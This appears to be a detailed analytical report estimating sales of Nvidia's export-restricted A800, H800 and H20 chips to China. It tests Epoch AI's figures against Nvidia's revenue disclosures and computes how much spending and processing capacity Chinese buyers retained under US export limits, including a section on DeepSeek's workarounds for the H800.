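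Outside estimates for the H20 agree with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2024 add up to about 963,000 chips, with a range of 743,000 to 1.25 million. SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would sell over a million H20s that year. Epoch AI also cites a February 2025 Reuters report in which analysts estimated about 1 million, worth over $12 billion. However, $12 billion for a million chips implies a price of about $12,000 each, the same price Epoch AI took from the press. If the real price was different, all these estimates could be wrong.

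Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. If all of these were H20s, the two companies bought 460,000, or 48% of Epoch AI's total for the year, leaving about 500,000 for Alibaba, Baidu and everyone else, which is a plausible split. The estimate also makes a much lower total unlikely, because a total of 500,000 would leave only about 40,000 for other buyers. It is less useful for checking whether Epoch AI's total is too high, because nobody has published a similar count for all the remaining buyers.

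ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases of foreign AI chips at over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Its figures for the A800, H800 and H20 come directly from Epoch AI's data, so they don't independently support Epoch AI's figures. It also counts the H20s sold outside China in mid-2025 as Chinese purchases.

ChinaTalk adds the other legal imports. It estimates that Chinese companies bought about 198,000 A100s before the October 2022 rule, equivalent to 62,000 H100s. This is its least certain figure for Nvidia, because Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide and an analyst must guess China's share. Purchases from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in general-purpose AI chips, add about 22,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all from the MI308X, AMD's downgraded chip for China. The A800, H800 and H20 account for 82% of the total, so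 Nvidia's downgraded chips are a good guide to what China imported legally after October 2022. The total excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

### What Nvidia counts as Chinese revenue

Nvidia's annual accounts give revenue from China, including Hong Kong, which should set an upper limit on how many chips the company sold there. The limit is loose because the figure covers every product and Nvidia has used two definitions of a Chinese sale.

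Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report for the fiscal year ending in January 2025, assigns revenue to the customer's billing location. Starting in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the company assigned revenue to the location of the customer's headquarters. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) also gives figures for fiscal 2024 and 2025 on the new basis.

| Fiscal year | China revenue by billing location | China revenue by customer headquarters | Worldwide compute revenue |
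|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | – | $11.3 billion |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | $12.3 billion | $39.0 billion |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion | $102.2 billion |
| 2026 | – | $19.7 billion | $162.4 billion |

Mixing the two definitions can reverse a trend. Measured by headquarters in both years, Chinese revenue fell by 21% in the year the government restricted the H20. Comparing the $17.1 billion in the fiscal 2025 report with the $19.7 billion in the next one would instead show growth of 15%.

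Nvidia's revenue by country does not show where its chips went, whether it is based on customers' billing locations or their headquarters. Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue by billing location in fiscal 2025 but received less than 2% of shipments, because customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices. Nvidia's switch to headquarters removed the separate line for Singapore and raised reported revenue by $16.2 billion for the United States, $7.9 billion for China and $3.0 billion for Taiwan.

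Chinese companies spent the extra $7.9 billion through offices or subsidiaries outside China. Some of it may have paid for H20s that went to China, and some for equipment that stayed abroad. If a Chinese company orders servers for a data centre in Malaysia, the headquarters definition counts the sale as Chinese although the chips never enter China.

Sales through server makers create the opposite problem. Some of Nvidia's direct customers build its chips into servers and sell them on. If a Taiwanese manufacturer buys H20s and sells the finished servers to Tencent, Nvidia may record the revenue under Taiwan on either definition. For fiscal 2026, the company estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe, but it did not say where the other 24% came from.

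Epoch AI's table implies that Nvidia sold about 1.06 million H20s in fiscal 2025, worth $12.9 billion at $12,200 each. That is 75% of Nvidia's Chinese revenue by customers' billing location, or 51% by customers' headquarters, so the estimate fits within either total. The remaining revenue has to cover Nvidia's other sales to Chinese customers, including gaming chips, networking equipment, and products for workstations and cars.

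The comparison is partly circular, however, because Epoch AI estimated H20 sales using China's share of Nvidia's worldwide revenue, which was 13.1% ($17.1 billion of $130.5 billion). Applying that share to compute revenue assumes that Chinese customers bought compute, gaming and networking products in the same proportions as everyone else, which leaves $3.7 billion for products other than compute. If Chinese customers instead accounted for 30% of Nvidia's $11.4 billion in gaming revenue, they would have spent about $5.6 billion on products other than compute, and the H20 estimate would fall by about 14%. Including purchases billed through Singapore would raise the estimate.

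The previous year's accounts suggest that such billing became more important. The A800s and H800s in Epoch AI's table for 2023 were worth about $4.6 billion, which leaves $5.7 billion of that fiscal year's Chinese billings for other products. In fiscal 2025 the remainder was only $4.2 billion, although Nvidia's worldwide revenue from products other than compute had grown by 29%. Epoch AI may have counted too few chips in 2023 or too many in 2024. It sets sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip, to zero for lack of information, so some of the $5.7 billion may have come from accelerators missing from its table. A change in billing would also explain the drop. The gap between the two definitions of Chinese revenue widened from $2.0 billion to $7.9 billion over the same period, which suggests that Chinese companies were putting more of their purchases through other countries.

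### How much of the H20's growth is an assumption

Epoch AI estimates that H20 sales rose by 45% between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. These estimates reveal little about Chinese demand, because Epoch AI calculated each quarter's sales by multiplying Nvidia's worldwide compute revenue by a roughly constant 13% and dividing by a constant price. The estimates rose because worldwide revenue rose, and the method would have produced the same increase whether Chinese purchases had stayed flat or doubled.

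Epoch AI's estimate of 139,000 H20s for January to March 2024 assumes that China accounted for 13% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but Nvidia said in early 2024 that the share was in the mid-single digits. A 5% share would lower the estimate to about 54,000, half the lower end of Epoch AI's 90% range. The published range therefore covers ordinary errors in the price and the share, but not sales this low at the start of the period.

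If H20 sales started slowly, they may have caught up later in the year, with the H20's share rising above 13%. The annual total would then be about right, but growth would have been much steeper than the table suggests. Alternatively, the share may have climbed gradually to the 13% that Nvidia's disclosure implies for the quarter to April 2025. A steady climb from 5% to 13% would reduce the fiscal 2025 total from 1.06 million chips to roughly 700,000.

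The outside evidence favours a later catch-up. Analysts put 2024 sales at about a million. If the total were only 700,000, ByteDance and Tencent alone would have bought about two-thirds of all H20s, assuming Omdia's chips were all of that model. The estimate of roughly a million H20s in the first year is therefore reasonable, but Epoch AI's quarterly figures can't be used to measure how quickly Chinese companies took up the chip. The quarterly figures for the A800 and H800 have the same limitation because they also assume a roughly constant share of Nvidia's worldwide revenue.

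## Measuring a slight downgrade: the A800 and H800

The A800 and H800 had less interconnect bandwidth than the A100 and H100 (a third less for the A800, 56% less for the H800) but were otherwise almost unchanged in the features that matter for AI. Their sales, from late 2022 to October 2023, show how buyers respond when a limit leaves most of a chip's value intact. H100-equivalents don't count interconnect bandwidth, so capacity retention can differ from spending retention only if Chinese buyers paid higher prices or bought more of the older generation. The main uncertainty is how much they would have bought without the limit.

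### Sales by quarter

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates by calendar quarter. Spending is calculated from the prices in its dataset, $12,000 for an A800 and $30,000 for an H800. The last column divides that spending by the value of all the A100s, H100s, H200s, A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold worldwide. The dataset lists the H100 at $25,000, but that is an average over all the years it was sold. The column uses $30,000 instead, because Epoch AI assumes the H100 and H800 had similar prices in 2023.

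| Quarter | A800s | H800s | Spending | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's sales of these chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2022 | 28,100 | 0 | $0.34 billion | 8,900 | 13% |
| January–March 2023 | 29,300 | 7,400 | $0.57 billion | 16,600 | 19% |
| April–June 2023 | 26,200 | 32,300 | $1.28 billion | 40,500 | 19% |
| July–September 2023 | 28,400 | 56,800 | $2.04 billion | 65,700 | 19% |
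| October–December 2023 | 9,100 | 20,000 | $0.71 billion | 22,800 | 5% |

A800 sales stayed between 26,000 and 29,000 a quarter from the start until the ban, while H800 sales rose almost eightfold between the first and third quarters of 2023. Epoch AI's 90% range for third-quarter H800 sales is 45,700 to 70,300. The last row covers only about three weeks of legal sales.

The steady 19% share is Epoch AI's assumption, so the rise in H800 sales mostly reflects Nvidia's growing output of Hopper chips. Sales of the full H100 also rose 4.6-fold over the same two quarters.

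Nvidia's comments are better evidence of how fast buyers switched. In November 2022 the company told investors that the new restrictions had reduced revenue in the quarter just ended, but that sales of "alternative products into China" had largely offset the loss (transcript in AllMind AI's *Q3 2023 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*). That quarter ended on 30 October, about two months after the government's letter and nine days before the reported release of the A800. Epoch AI dates the first A800 shipments to October, so some of the alternatives may have been early A800s. Others may have been older or weaker chips that the rule did not cover.

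Chinese demand was weak at the time for other reasons. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia Q3 FY23 results* attributes Nvidia's data-centre growth of just 1% over the previous quarter partly to softness in China. The 13% share in the table's first row may therefore reflect a weak market and the A800 being on sale for only part of the quarter, rather than reluctance to buy it.

### How much spending moved

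According to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2023 that Chinese demand was within its historical range of 20 to 25% of data-centre revenue, counting both compute and networking. She was describing the quarter to 30 July, nine months after the rule took effect. The historical range is a useful benchmark for what China would have spent without the limit.

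The two ends of that range give two assumptions about what China would otherwise have bought:

- China would have accounted for 20% of Nvidia's sales, which fits a market that was already weak in 2022.
- China would have accounted for 25%, which fits a market that kept pace with the AI boom at the top of its usual range.

If Nvidia's total sales would have been the same with or without the export limits, spending retention is China's actual share divided by its assumed share. That is a fair approximation for 2023, when H100s were reportedly so scarce everywhere that an additional one for a Chinese company would probably have meant one fewer for another buyer. Kress told investors that even a ban on data-centre GPU sales to China would have no immediate material effect on Nvidia's results, because demand elsewhere was so strong.

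Epoch AI's figures imply total sales of $10.5 billion for these chips from July to September 2023. Chinese companies spent $2.04 billion on the A800 and H800. Spending retention was therefore 97% if their share would otherwise have been 20% ($2.10 billion), and 78% if it would have been 25% ($2.62 billion). If Nvidia could have made extra chips for China without reducing sales elsewhere, the 78% figure would fall to 73%, and the 97% figure would barely change.

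Capacity retention is almost the same. Chinese buyers paid about $31,100 per H100-equivalent that quarter, and buyers elsewhere paid about $30,500. The 2% difference arises because the older A800 and A100 cost more, at about $38,000 per H100-equivalent, and the A800 made up 17% of Chinese spending while the A100 made up 8% of spending elsewhere. In late 2022, Chinese buyers paid about 11% more for capacity because Nvidia was already shipping the H100 but had no Hopper chip for China.

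The H800 may also have cost more than the H100. If the H100 sold for $25,000 in 2023 and the H800 for $30,000, China's spending share rises to 22%, and spending retention becomes 111% or 89%. Capacity retention falls slightly, to 92% or 74%, because each dollar bought less capacity.

### If the sales estimates are too low

Epoch AI's estimate of China's share, 19.5% before rounding, is just below the range Kress gave. Since Nvidia's total revenue is public, an analyst who counts too few chips for China must be counting too many for other countries. Retention rises in direct proportion to the correction. The table applies this correction to the period from July through September 2023, with the H100 and H800 both priced at $30,000.

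| China's actual share | Spending | H100-equivalents | Spending retention (20% / 25% assumed) | Capacity retention (20% / 25% assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5% (Epoch AI) | $2.04 billion | 65,700 | 97% / 78% | 96% / 76% |
| 20% | $2.10 billion | 67,500 | 100% / 80% | 98% / 78% |
| 25% | $2.62 billion | 84,300 | 125% / 100% | 123% / 98% |

If Kress's range is right for both the actual and the assumed share, spending retention was between 80% and 125%. For retention to be at either extreme, China's share would have had to move from one end of the range to the other just as the rule took effect. A value near 100% is more likely, since she described the share as normal.

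A second statement allows for a larger error. In November 2023 Kress said that China and other affected destinations had "consistently contributed approximately 20%-25%" of data-centre revenue over the past few quarters (MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*). This time she counted only products that had just come under the licence requirement. *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China* (King, 2023) reports data-centre revenue of $14.5 billion for the quarter to 29 October, so these sales came to between $2.9 billion and $3.6 billion. Epoch AI's figures imply only about $2.2 billion of A800 and H800 sales for the same quarter.

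The difference may not be an error in Epoch AI's count, because Kress's figure also includes Vietnam, certain countries in the Middle East, and several products besides the A800 and H800. If the whole difference did consist of A800s and H800s for China, sales would have been 30 to 63% higher than Epoch AI estimates. Spending retention would then be 127 to 159% under the 20% assumption, and 102 to 127% under the 25% assumption.

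Retention above 100% means that buyers spent more than they would have without the limit. Chinese companies, which reportedly placed $5 billion of orders in 2023, could have done so to stockpile chips before the rules tightened. Retention raised by stockpiling would be weak evidence of how good a substitute the H800 was.

The benchmark could also be wrong. Kress did not say which years her historical range covered, and it may include quarters after the rule. Even without the rule, Chinese companies might have increased their share of Nvidia's sales once ChatGPT set off a worldwide race to build language models. If that share would have reached 30%, spending retention falls to 65% using Epoch AI's figures. Kress said in August 2023 that growth was strongest in the United States, which makes a jump to 30% seem unlikely, although American purchases may have grown faster partly because American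 buyers faced no limit.

So most of the money, and probably nearly all of it, moved to the downgraded chips under any of these assumptions. Chinese companies also got almost as much processing performance for their money as buyers elsewhere.

### What the slower links cost DeepSeek

None of these figures accounts for the chips' lost bandwidth. The most detailed public evidence on that loss comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, just under 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of total H800 sales. The company's technical report (DeepSeek, 2024) describes the training, and a paper by its engineers, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), discusses the hardware at more length.

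DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. In most layers, a small routing network picks 8 of 256 sub-networks, called experts, for each token, and one further expert processes every token. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips had to keep sending tokens to each other and returning the results. This communication took about as long as the computation, so if the chips had alternated between the two, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

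The tokens travelled over two networks. Inside each server, NVLink connected eight chips. Nvidia had slowed this link to 400 GB/s, or 200 GB/s in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. Between servers, each chip had an InfiniBand network card that carried 50 GB/s, a speed the export limit did not reduce. DeepSeek fitted eight of these cards to every server, partly to make up for the slower NVLink.

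DeepSeek's most direct response to the slower NVLink was to avoid tensor parallelism during training. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication and must combine their partial results in every layer, which requires very fast links. The method also spreads a layer's memory needs over several chips, so without it DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. It recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them, and kept a running average of the parameters in the servers' ordinary memory. The company describes the extra work as minor.

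DeepSeek also restricted routing so that each token went to at most four servers. Without this limit, a token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, and the sending chip would have to transmit the token over InfiniBand eight times. With the limit, the chip sent at most four copies, one to each server, and NVLink passed them on to the chips that held the chosen experts. However, the restriction means the model cannot always use the eight experts that its router rates highest. DeepSeek tested the method on smaller models first, but neither paper isolates its effect on the quality of the final model.

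DeepSeek shrank the messages by sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. It kept 16 bits for the results sent back, where accuracy mattered more, so total traffic fell by about a quarter. In tests on two smaller models, training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic changed the loss, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.25%.

Most of the remaining communication took place while the chips were computing. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that pairs two batches of work so a chip can calculate with one while exchanging data for the other. DualPipe uses more memory because it keeps two copies of the model's parameters. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), later work found the second copy unnecessary.

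The larger loss was in processing power. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each H800, or 15%, to move data. While those blocks were moving data, their matrix-multiplication units were almost idle.

### How much of that cost came from the export limit

Fifteen per cent probably overestimates the damage from the slower NVLink, because an H100 cluster with the same network cards would also have needed some blocks to move data. DeepSeek's figures suggest that InfiniBand was the tighter bottleneck for expert traffic. NVLink's 160 GB/s was 3.2 times InfiniBand's 50 GB/s, so a chip could forward each arriving token to about 3.2 experts in a server before NVLink became the limit. With four servers, that allows about 13 experts per token without adding communication time. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8, so the slowed link still had spare capacity, and a faster one would have done little for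 expert traffic.

The same is true of inference, where DeepSeek sent expert traffic entirely through the network cards. Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum speed for a system in which each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts and consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back:

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

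Doubling this to allow for two overlapping batches and multiplying by the model's 61 layers gives 14.8 milliseconds per token, or about 67 tokens per second for each user. The calculation does not include NVLink, so an H100 with the same network cards would have the same limit.

As a pessimistic estimate, one can still attribute the full 15% to the export limit. Based on Epoch AI's sales figures, capacity retention for July to September 2023 then falls from 96% to 81% if China would otherwise have bought 20% of Nvidia's chips, and from 76% to 65% if it would have bought 25%. This estimate excludes any loss from avoiding tensor parallelism, which would have to be measured by a direct comparison.

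Neither paper reports the same training run on H100s. Zhao and colleagues measured 432 trillion useful operations per second on each H800, about 44% of the chip's 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, and the measured rate is about 22% of that peak. No training run reaches a chip's theoretical peak, so it is hard to say how much of the unused performance is due to the slower links.

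The 15% also leaves out labour. DeepSeek's engineers built their own training software and tuned the communication code with low-level instructions for Nvidia's chips. The company estimates that the final training run cost $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each, but that excludes earlier research and experiments. A less skilled company might have lost more performance to the H800's links. But DeepSeek published much of its method and released its communication code, so others did not have to repeat all the work.

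Getting enough chips may have been a bigger problem for DeepSeek than slow links between them. Its network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but the company deployed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints" that they don't name. Even if the slower links wasted 15% of each chip's computing capacity, that loss would be small compared with the capacity lost by running a cluster one-eighth of the size the network could support.

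### Whether such limits are futile

DeepSeek's success with the H800 seems to support the broader argument that limits on hardware cannot work. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) made this argument a few weeks before DeepSeek released V3. It argued that better software lets companies train leading models on permitted chips, so chipmakers can answer each new threshold with another chip just below it. DeepSeek used some of the techniques the paper lists: mixtures of experts, lower-precision arithmetic, and software that divides a model among many chips. The paper recommends that the government identify harmful uses of AI, set benchmarks for them, and test what models trained on limited hardware can do.

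Gupta and colleagues' main example is Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent trained on H20s and which matched or beat other leading open models on several tests. It shows that a company can train a strong model on H20s, but not how many more chips or months Tencent needed than it would have with H100s. They also say the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance. Its processing performance is 15% of the H100's, so they understate the downgrade and the extra hardware Tencent probably needed.

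Defenders of export limits can reply that the 2022 rule limited the wrong specification. DeepSeek showed that good engineering could make up for much of the H800's lost bandwidth, which is evidence against limiting interconnect bandwidth. It is only weak evidence about limiting processing performance, because the H800 was never subject to such a limit. Gupta and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that the bandwidth threshold failed to account for the models that companies could train on chips below it. The Bureau of Industry and Security evidently agreed, because it dropped the interconnect test a year after the rule.

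The reply is convincing for the H800, but it does not address the argument about software. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for a conventional model with 405 billion parameters. That tenfold saving would weaken a limit on processing performance as much as one on bandwidth if the purpose is to stop anyone from training a model of a certain ability. It matters much less if the purpose is to keep Chinese companies behind American ones, because American companies can also use mixtures of experts, and on more chips.

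## Measuring a severe downgrade: the H20

DeepSeek's engineers could work around the H800's slower links, but the October 2023 rule limited processing performance. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit that rule, is therefore a harder test of substitution. It had 15% of the H100's processing performance and 119% of its memory bandwidth, and cost a little less than half as much as the H100. By early 2025 Chinese companies were spending about twice as much per quarter on H20s as they had in any quarter on the A800 and H800 combined, and they were probably getting less processing capacity for the money.

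### A slow start

For several months after the government banned the A800 and H800, Nvidia had little to offer Chinese data centres. Nvidia (2024) reported $4.0 billion of revenue from China, for all products, in the quarter to 29 October 2023. Revenue in the next quarter was about $1.9 billion, calculated by subtracting the $8.4 billion for the first nine months of the fiscal year from the full-year total of $10.3 billion.

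Worldwide data-centre revenue rose 27% in that quarter to $18.4 billion, while data-centre sales to China "declined significantly", according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*. Lim (2024), in *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*, reported that China's share had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage. If that share was 5%, Chinese customers spent $0.9 billion. Their historical share of 20 to 25% would have been $3.7 billion to $4.6 billion, so spending retention was 20 to 25%.

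Much of this drop was a supply problem. Nvidia told investors in February 2024 that it had started shipping alternatives that needed no licence, and that it expected China's share to stay about the same in the following quarter (transcript lines on CapEdge, a site that annotates company documents). TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* reported that important clients would get small batches of H20s in the first quarter and that a wider release would follow in the second. Low purchases before about April are therefore weak evidence of what buyers wanted.

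By May, weak demand had left Nvidia with more H20s than it could easily sell, and it was cutting prices, according to a Reuters story summarised in TechNode's *Nvidia cuts prices in China amid competition with Huawei chips* (2024). TechPowerUp had reported a price of 1.4 million yuan for a server with eight H20s early in the year. DT Next's *Nvidia cuts China prices in Huawei chip fight, sources say* gives 1.1 to 1.3 million yuan in May, 7 to 21% less. A single H20 cost about 100,000 yuan, or roughly $14,000, while Huawei's Ascend 910B cost more than 120,000 yuan. A shortage would have pushed prices up, so the cuts are the best evidence that Chinese companies hesitated to buy the H20 even when they could get it.

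Huawei's chip was a serious alternative on paper. Epoch AI cites a TPP of 5,120 for the 910B, more than twice the H20's 2,368, and counts each 910B as about 0.35 H100-equivalents. Dividing the price of an eight-chip server by its capacity gives the cost of one H100-equivalent:

- 250,000 yuan for an H800 server, which sold for about 2 million yuan in 2023;
- 460,000 to 530,000 yuan for a 910B server, at 1.3 to 1.5 million;
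- 920,000 to 1,090,000 yuan for an H20 server, at 1.1 to 1.3 million.

Even after the price cuts, a Chinese company buying the H20 paid about four times as much per unit of processing capacity as a year earlier, and about twice as much as Huawei charged. The H20 did have advantages, including faster memory and links. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions* puts Huawei's 910B only about 10% ahead of the H20 in AI workloads, a far smaller lead than it has in processing performance.

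Reuters also reported, according to Evertiq, that five state or state-affiliated buyers expressed interest in the H20 over six months, while more than a dozen expressed interest in the 910B. Such buyers have political reasons to prefer a domestic chip, so they are a poor guide to private companies. But private interest seems to have been weak too, since Techzine named Alibaba as the only company approaching Nvidia. Nearly all these details of the May market come from the same Reuters story, so the outlets that repeated it do not corroborate one another.

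Nvidia kept the H20 competitive by accepting a lower profit. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Reuters that the H20 cost more to make than the H100, because it has more memory, yet sold for half the price (quoted in ThePrint). Epoch AI puts the average H100 price for 2024 at about $28,200. At that price, the H20, with 15% of the H100's processing performance, would be worth $4,200 if buyers cared only about processing and $33,700 if they cared only about memory bandwidth. Its actual price was about $12,200. A maker with a smaller profit margin might have had to charge more, and would probably have sold fewer chips.

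### Spending and capacity by quarter

Sales recovered during 2024. The table below continues the quarterly series from 2023. It uses Epoch AI's unit estimates and its central H20 price for each year, $12,200 in 2024 and $11,400 in 2025. The last two columns compare Chinese purchases with the chips that Nvidia could not freely sell to China: the A100, H100 and H200 and, from late 2024, the much faster B200.

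| Quarter | Downgraded chips sold | Spending | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents of unrestricted chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | 85,200 A800s and H800s | $2.04 billion | 65,700 | 276,900 | 24% |
| October–December 2023 | 29,000 A800s and H800s | $0.71 billion | 22,800 | 426,900 | 5.3% |
| January–March 2024 | 139,100 H20s | $1.70 billion | 20,800 | 550,500 | 3.8% |
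| April–June 2024 | 223,800 H20s | $2.73 billion | 33,500 | 648,800 | 5.2% |
| July–September 2024 | 274,500 H20s | $3.35 billion | 41,100 | 791,300 | 5.2% |
| October–December 2024 | 325,400 H20s | $3.97 billion | 48,700 | 1,189,600 | 4.1% |
| January–March 2025 | 362,400 H20s | $4.13 billion | 54,200 | 1,645,100 | 3.3% |

Spending passed the 2023 peak in the second quarter of 2024, when it was 34% higher, and reached twice the peak in early 2025. Processing capacity did not recover as much. The 362,400 H20s bought in early 2025 had 82% of the capacity of the 85,200 chips that Chinese companies bought in the third quarter of 2023. By these estimates, the few weeks of legal A800 and H800 sales in October 2023 provided more capacity than the whole first quarter of H20 sales.

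Buyers in other countries were meanwhile getting far more. In the third quarter of 2023, Chinese companies bought about a quarter as much capacity as everyone else bought in unrestricted Nvidia chips:

65,700 ÷ 276,900 = 24%

In the first quarter of 2025, other buyers took about 328,900 H100s and H200s, which count as one H100-equivalent each, and 520,900 B200s, which count as about 2.53 each:

54,200 ÷ (328,900 + 520,900 × 2.53) = 54,200 ÷ 1,645,100, or about 3.3%

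The ratio fell by a factor of 7.2, which one can split into three parts:

- Chinese spending fell from 24% to 15% of what others spent on unrestricted chips, a factor of 1.6.
- Chinese buyers' price for one H100-equivalent rose from $31,100 to $76,200, a factor of 2.5.
- Other buyers' price for one H100-equivalent fell from $30,500 to $16,800, a factor of 1.8.

Multiplying the three factors gives 7.2. On a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide up a product, slower growth in Chinese spending accounts for about a quarter of the fall, the H20's high price per unit of processing for about 45%, and the arrival of better chips elsewhere for the remaining 30%. That last part would have grown even if nothing had changed in China, because the rule's thresholds stayed fixed while Nvidia's unrestricted chips improved.

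### Checking the rise against Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on the rise that does not depend on Epoch AI's constant 13% share of compute revenue. In the quarter to 27 April 2025, Nvidia billed customers in China $5.5 billion for all products and sold $4.6 billion of H20s (Nvidia, 2025). If it billed all the H20s to customers in China, the remaining $0.9 billion was for gaming chips, networking and all other products.

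If those other products also brought in $0.9 billion in each of the four preceding quarters, the rest of the Chinese revenue in those quarters would be H20 sales. The table uses the billing figures in Nvidia's quarterly reports, including Nvidia (2024) for the quarter to July, and the same H20 prices as before.

| Fiscal quarter | Revenue billed to China | Implied H20 sales | Implied H20s | H100-equivalents |
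|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2024 | $2.5 billion | $1.6 billion | 129,000 | 19,200 |
| May–July 2024 | $3.7 billion | $2.7 billion | 225,000 | 33,700 |
| August–October 2024 | $5.4 billion | $4.5 billion | 368,000 | 55,100 |
| November 2024–January 2025 | $5.5 billion | $4.6 billion | 377,000 | 56,400 |
| February–April 2025 | $5.5 billion | $4.6 billion (reported) | 404,000 | 60,400 |

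The four estimated quarters add up to $13.4 billion, or 13.1% of Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2025. Epoch AI's 13% is therefore about right for the full year but too high for the first quarter. Nvidia's compute revenue from February to April 2024 was $19.4 billion, and 13% of that is $2.5 billion, as much as the company billed to China for all its products. Some H20 orders may have gone through offices in other countries, but the accounts fit better with H20 sales starting more slowly and then rising faster.

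By this calculation, Chinese purchases almost tripled between the spring and autumn of 2024, and then levelled off. In December 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well* quoted the analyst Claus Aasholm as saying that H20 sales were growing by 50% per quarter. Nvidia's total Chinese revenue had indeed grown by 47% and 48% in the two latest reported quarters, but it grew by only 2% in the next one.

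The estimate's weakness is that sales of other products change from quarter to quarter. Nvidia's worldwide gaming revenue rose 48% between the quarters ending in January and April 2025. If Chinese gaming revenue rose similarly, other products brought in less than $0.9 billion in the quarter to January, and H20 sales were correspondingly higher. An error of $0.3 billion would change the estimate for a quarter by about 25,000 chips, too few to alter the pattern.

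The conclusion that capacity stayed below its 2023 peak depends on how quickly H20 sales grew during 2024. To match the peak of 65,700 H100-equivalents, Chinese companies would have had to buy about 440,000 H20s in one quarter. If sales had grown by 50% each quarter and reached Epoch AI's total of 963,000 for the year, they would have bought only 400,000 in the last quarter. Patel told Reuters in May that Nvidia would ship close to a million H20s to China in the second half of the year, or about 500,000 per quarter, which would have been enough. But a million H20s at $12,200 each would cost $12.2 billion, and Nvidia billed only $10.9 billion to China for all products between August 2024 and January 2025. His forecast could be right only if Chinese companies paid for many of the chips through other countries.

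It is less clear whether purchases in early 2025 fell short of the 2023 peak. Epoch AI's 90% range for the first quarter is 44,600 to 65,800 H100-equivalents, the top of which just reaches the peak. The higher count of about 446,000 chips, which allows for sales stopping on 9 April, comes to 66,700 H100-equivalents. The 2023 peak may also be an underestimate, because it would have been 84,300 if China's share of Nvidia's sales had been 25% that quarter. The safest reading is that Chinese companies spent twice as much as in 2023 to get, at best, about the same processing capacity. Even 66,700 H100-equivalents would be only 4% of what other buyers bought, so no plausible correction would bring China close to them.

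### How much spending and capacity buyers retained

Spending on unrestricted Nvidia chips more than tripled, from $8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2023 to $27.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025, so a doubling of spending would be slow growth by comparison. The natural benchmark for spending retention is again China's historical share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 20 to 25%.

According to public figures for the quarter to April 2025, the H20 brought in $4.6 billion of Nvidia's $34.2 billion in compute revenue, or 13.5%. Dividing that share by the assumed shares gives spending retention of 67% if China would have bought 20%, and 54% if it would have bought 25%.

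These figures cover only delivered chips. Including the $2.5 billion of H20s that Nvidia could not ship raises Chinese demand to $7.1 billion out of $36.7 billion, or 19.4%, and spending retention to 97% or 77%. These results are almost identical to those for the A800 and H800 in 2023, even though the H20 was a far more severe downgrade. But some companies were probably buying ahead of new restrictions, so the higher figures are best treated as an upper limit on lasting demand.

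For capacity retention, the relevant price ratio in the first quarter of 2025 was $76,200 ÷ $16,800, or 4.5. The H20's share of Nvidia's AI chip sales that quarter was 13% on Epoch AI's figures. If China would otherwise have bought 20%:

spending retention = 13% ÷ 20% = 65%

capacity retention = 65% ÷ 4.5 ≈ 14%

In the second quarter of 2024, before the B200 was on sale, the price ratio was only 2.9. With the same spending retention, capacity retention was about 22%. Chinese companies' capacity retention then fell over the following nine months, even though their share of total spending did not, because other customers got more processing for their money each quarter.

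The result for spending depends heavily on China's assumed share of Nvidia's sales, and the historical range may not apply to 2025. American technology companies were expanding unusually fast. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft planned to invest as much as $320 billion in AI and data centres that year. China's share might well have fallen even without an export limit. But Chinese companies might have expanded quickly too if they could have bought the best chips. The table shows the first quarter of 2025 under a range of assumptions.

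| What Chinese companies would have spent without the limit | Spending retention | Capacity retention |
|---|---|---|
| The same as at the 2023 peak, $2.04 billion | 202% | 45% |
| 13% of Nvidia's sales, which is what they did spend | 100% | 22% |
| 20% of Nvidia's sales | 65% | 14% |
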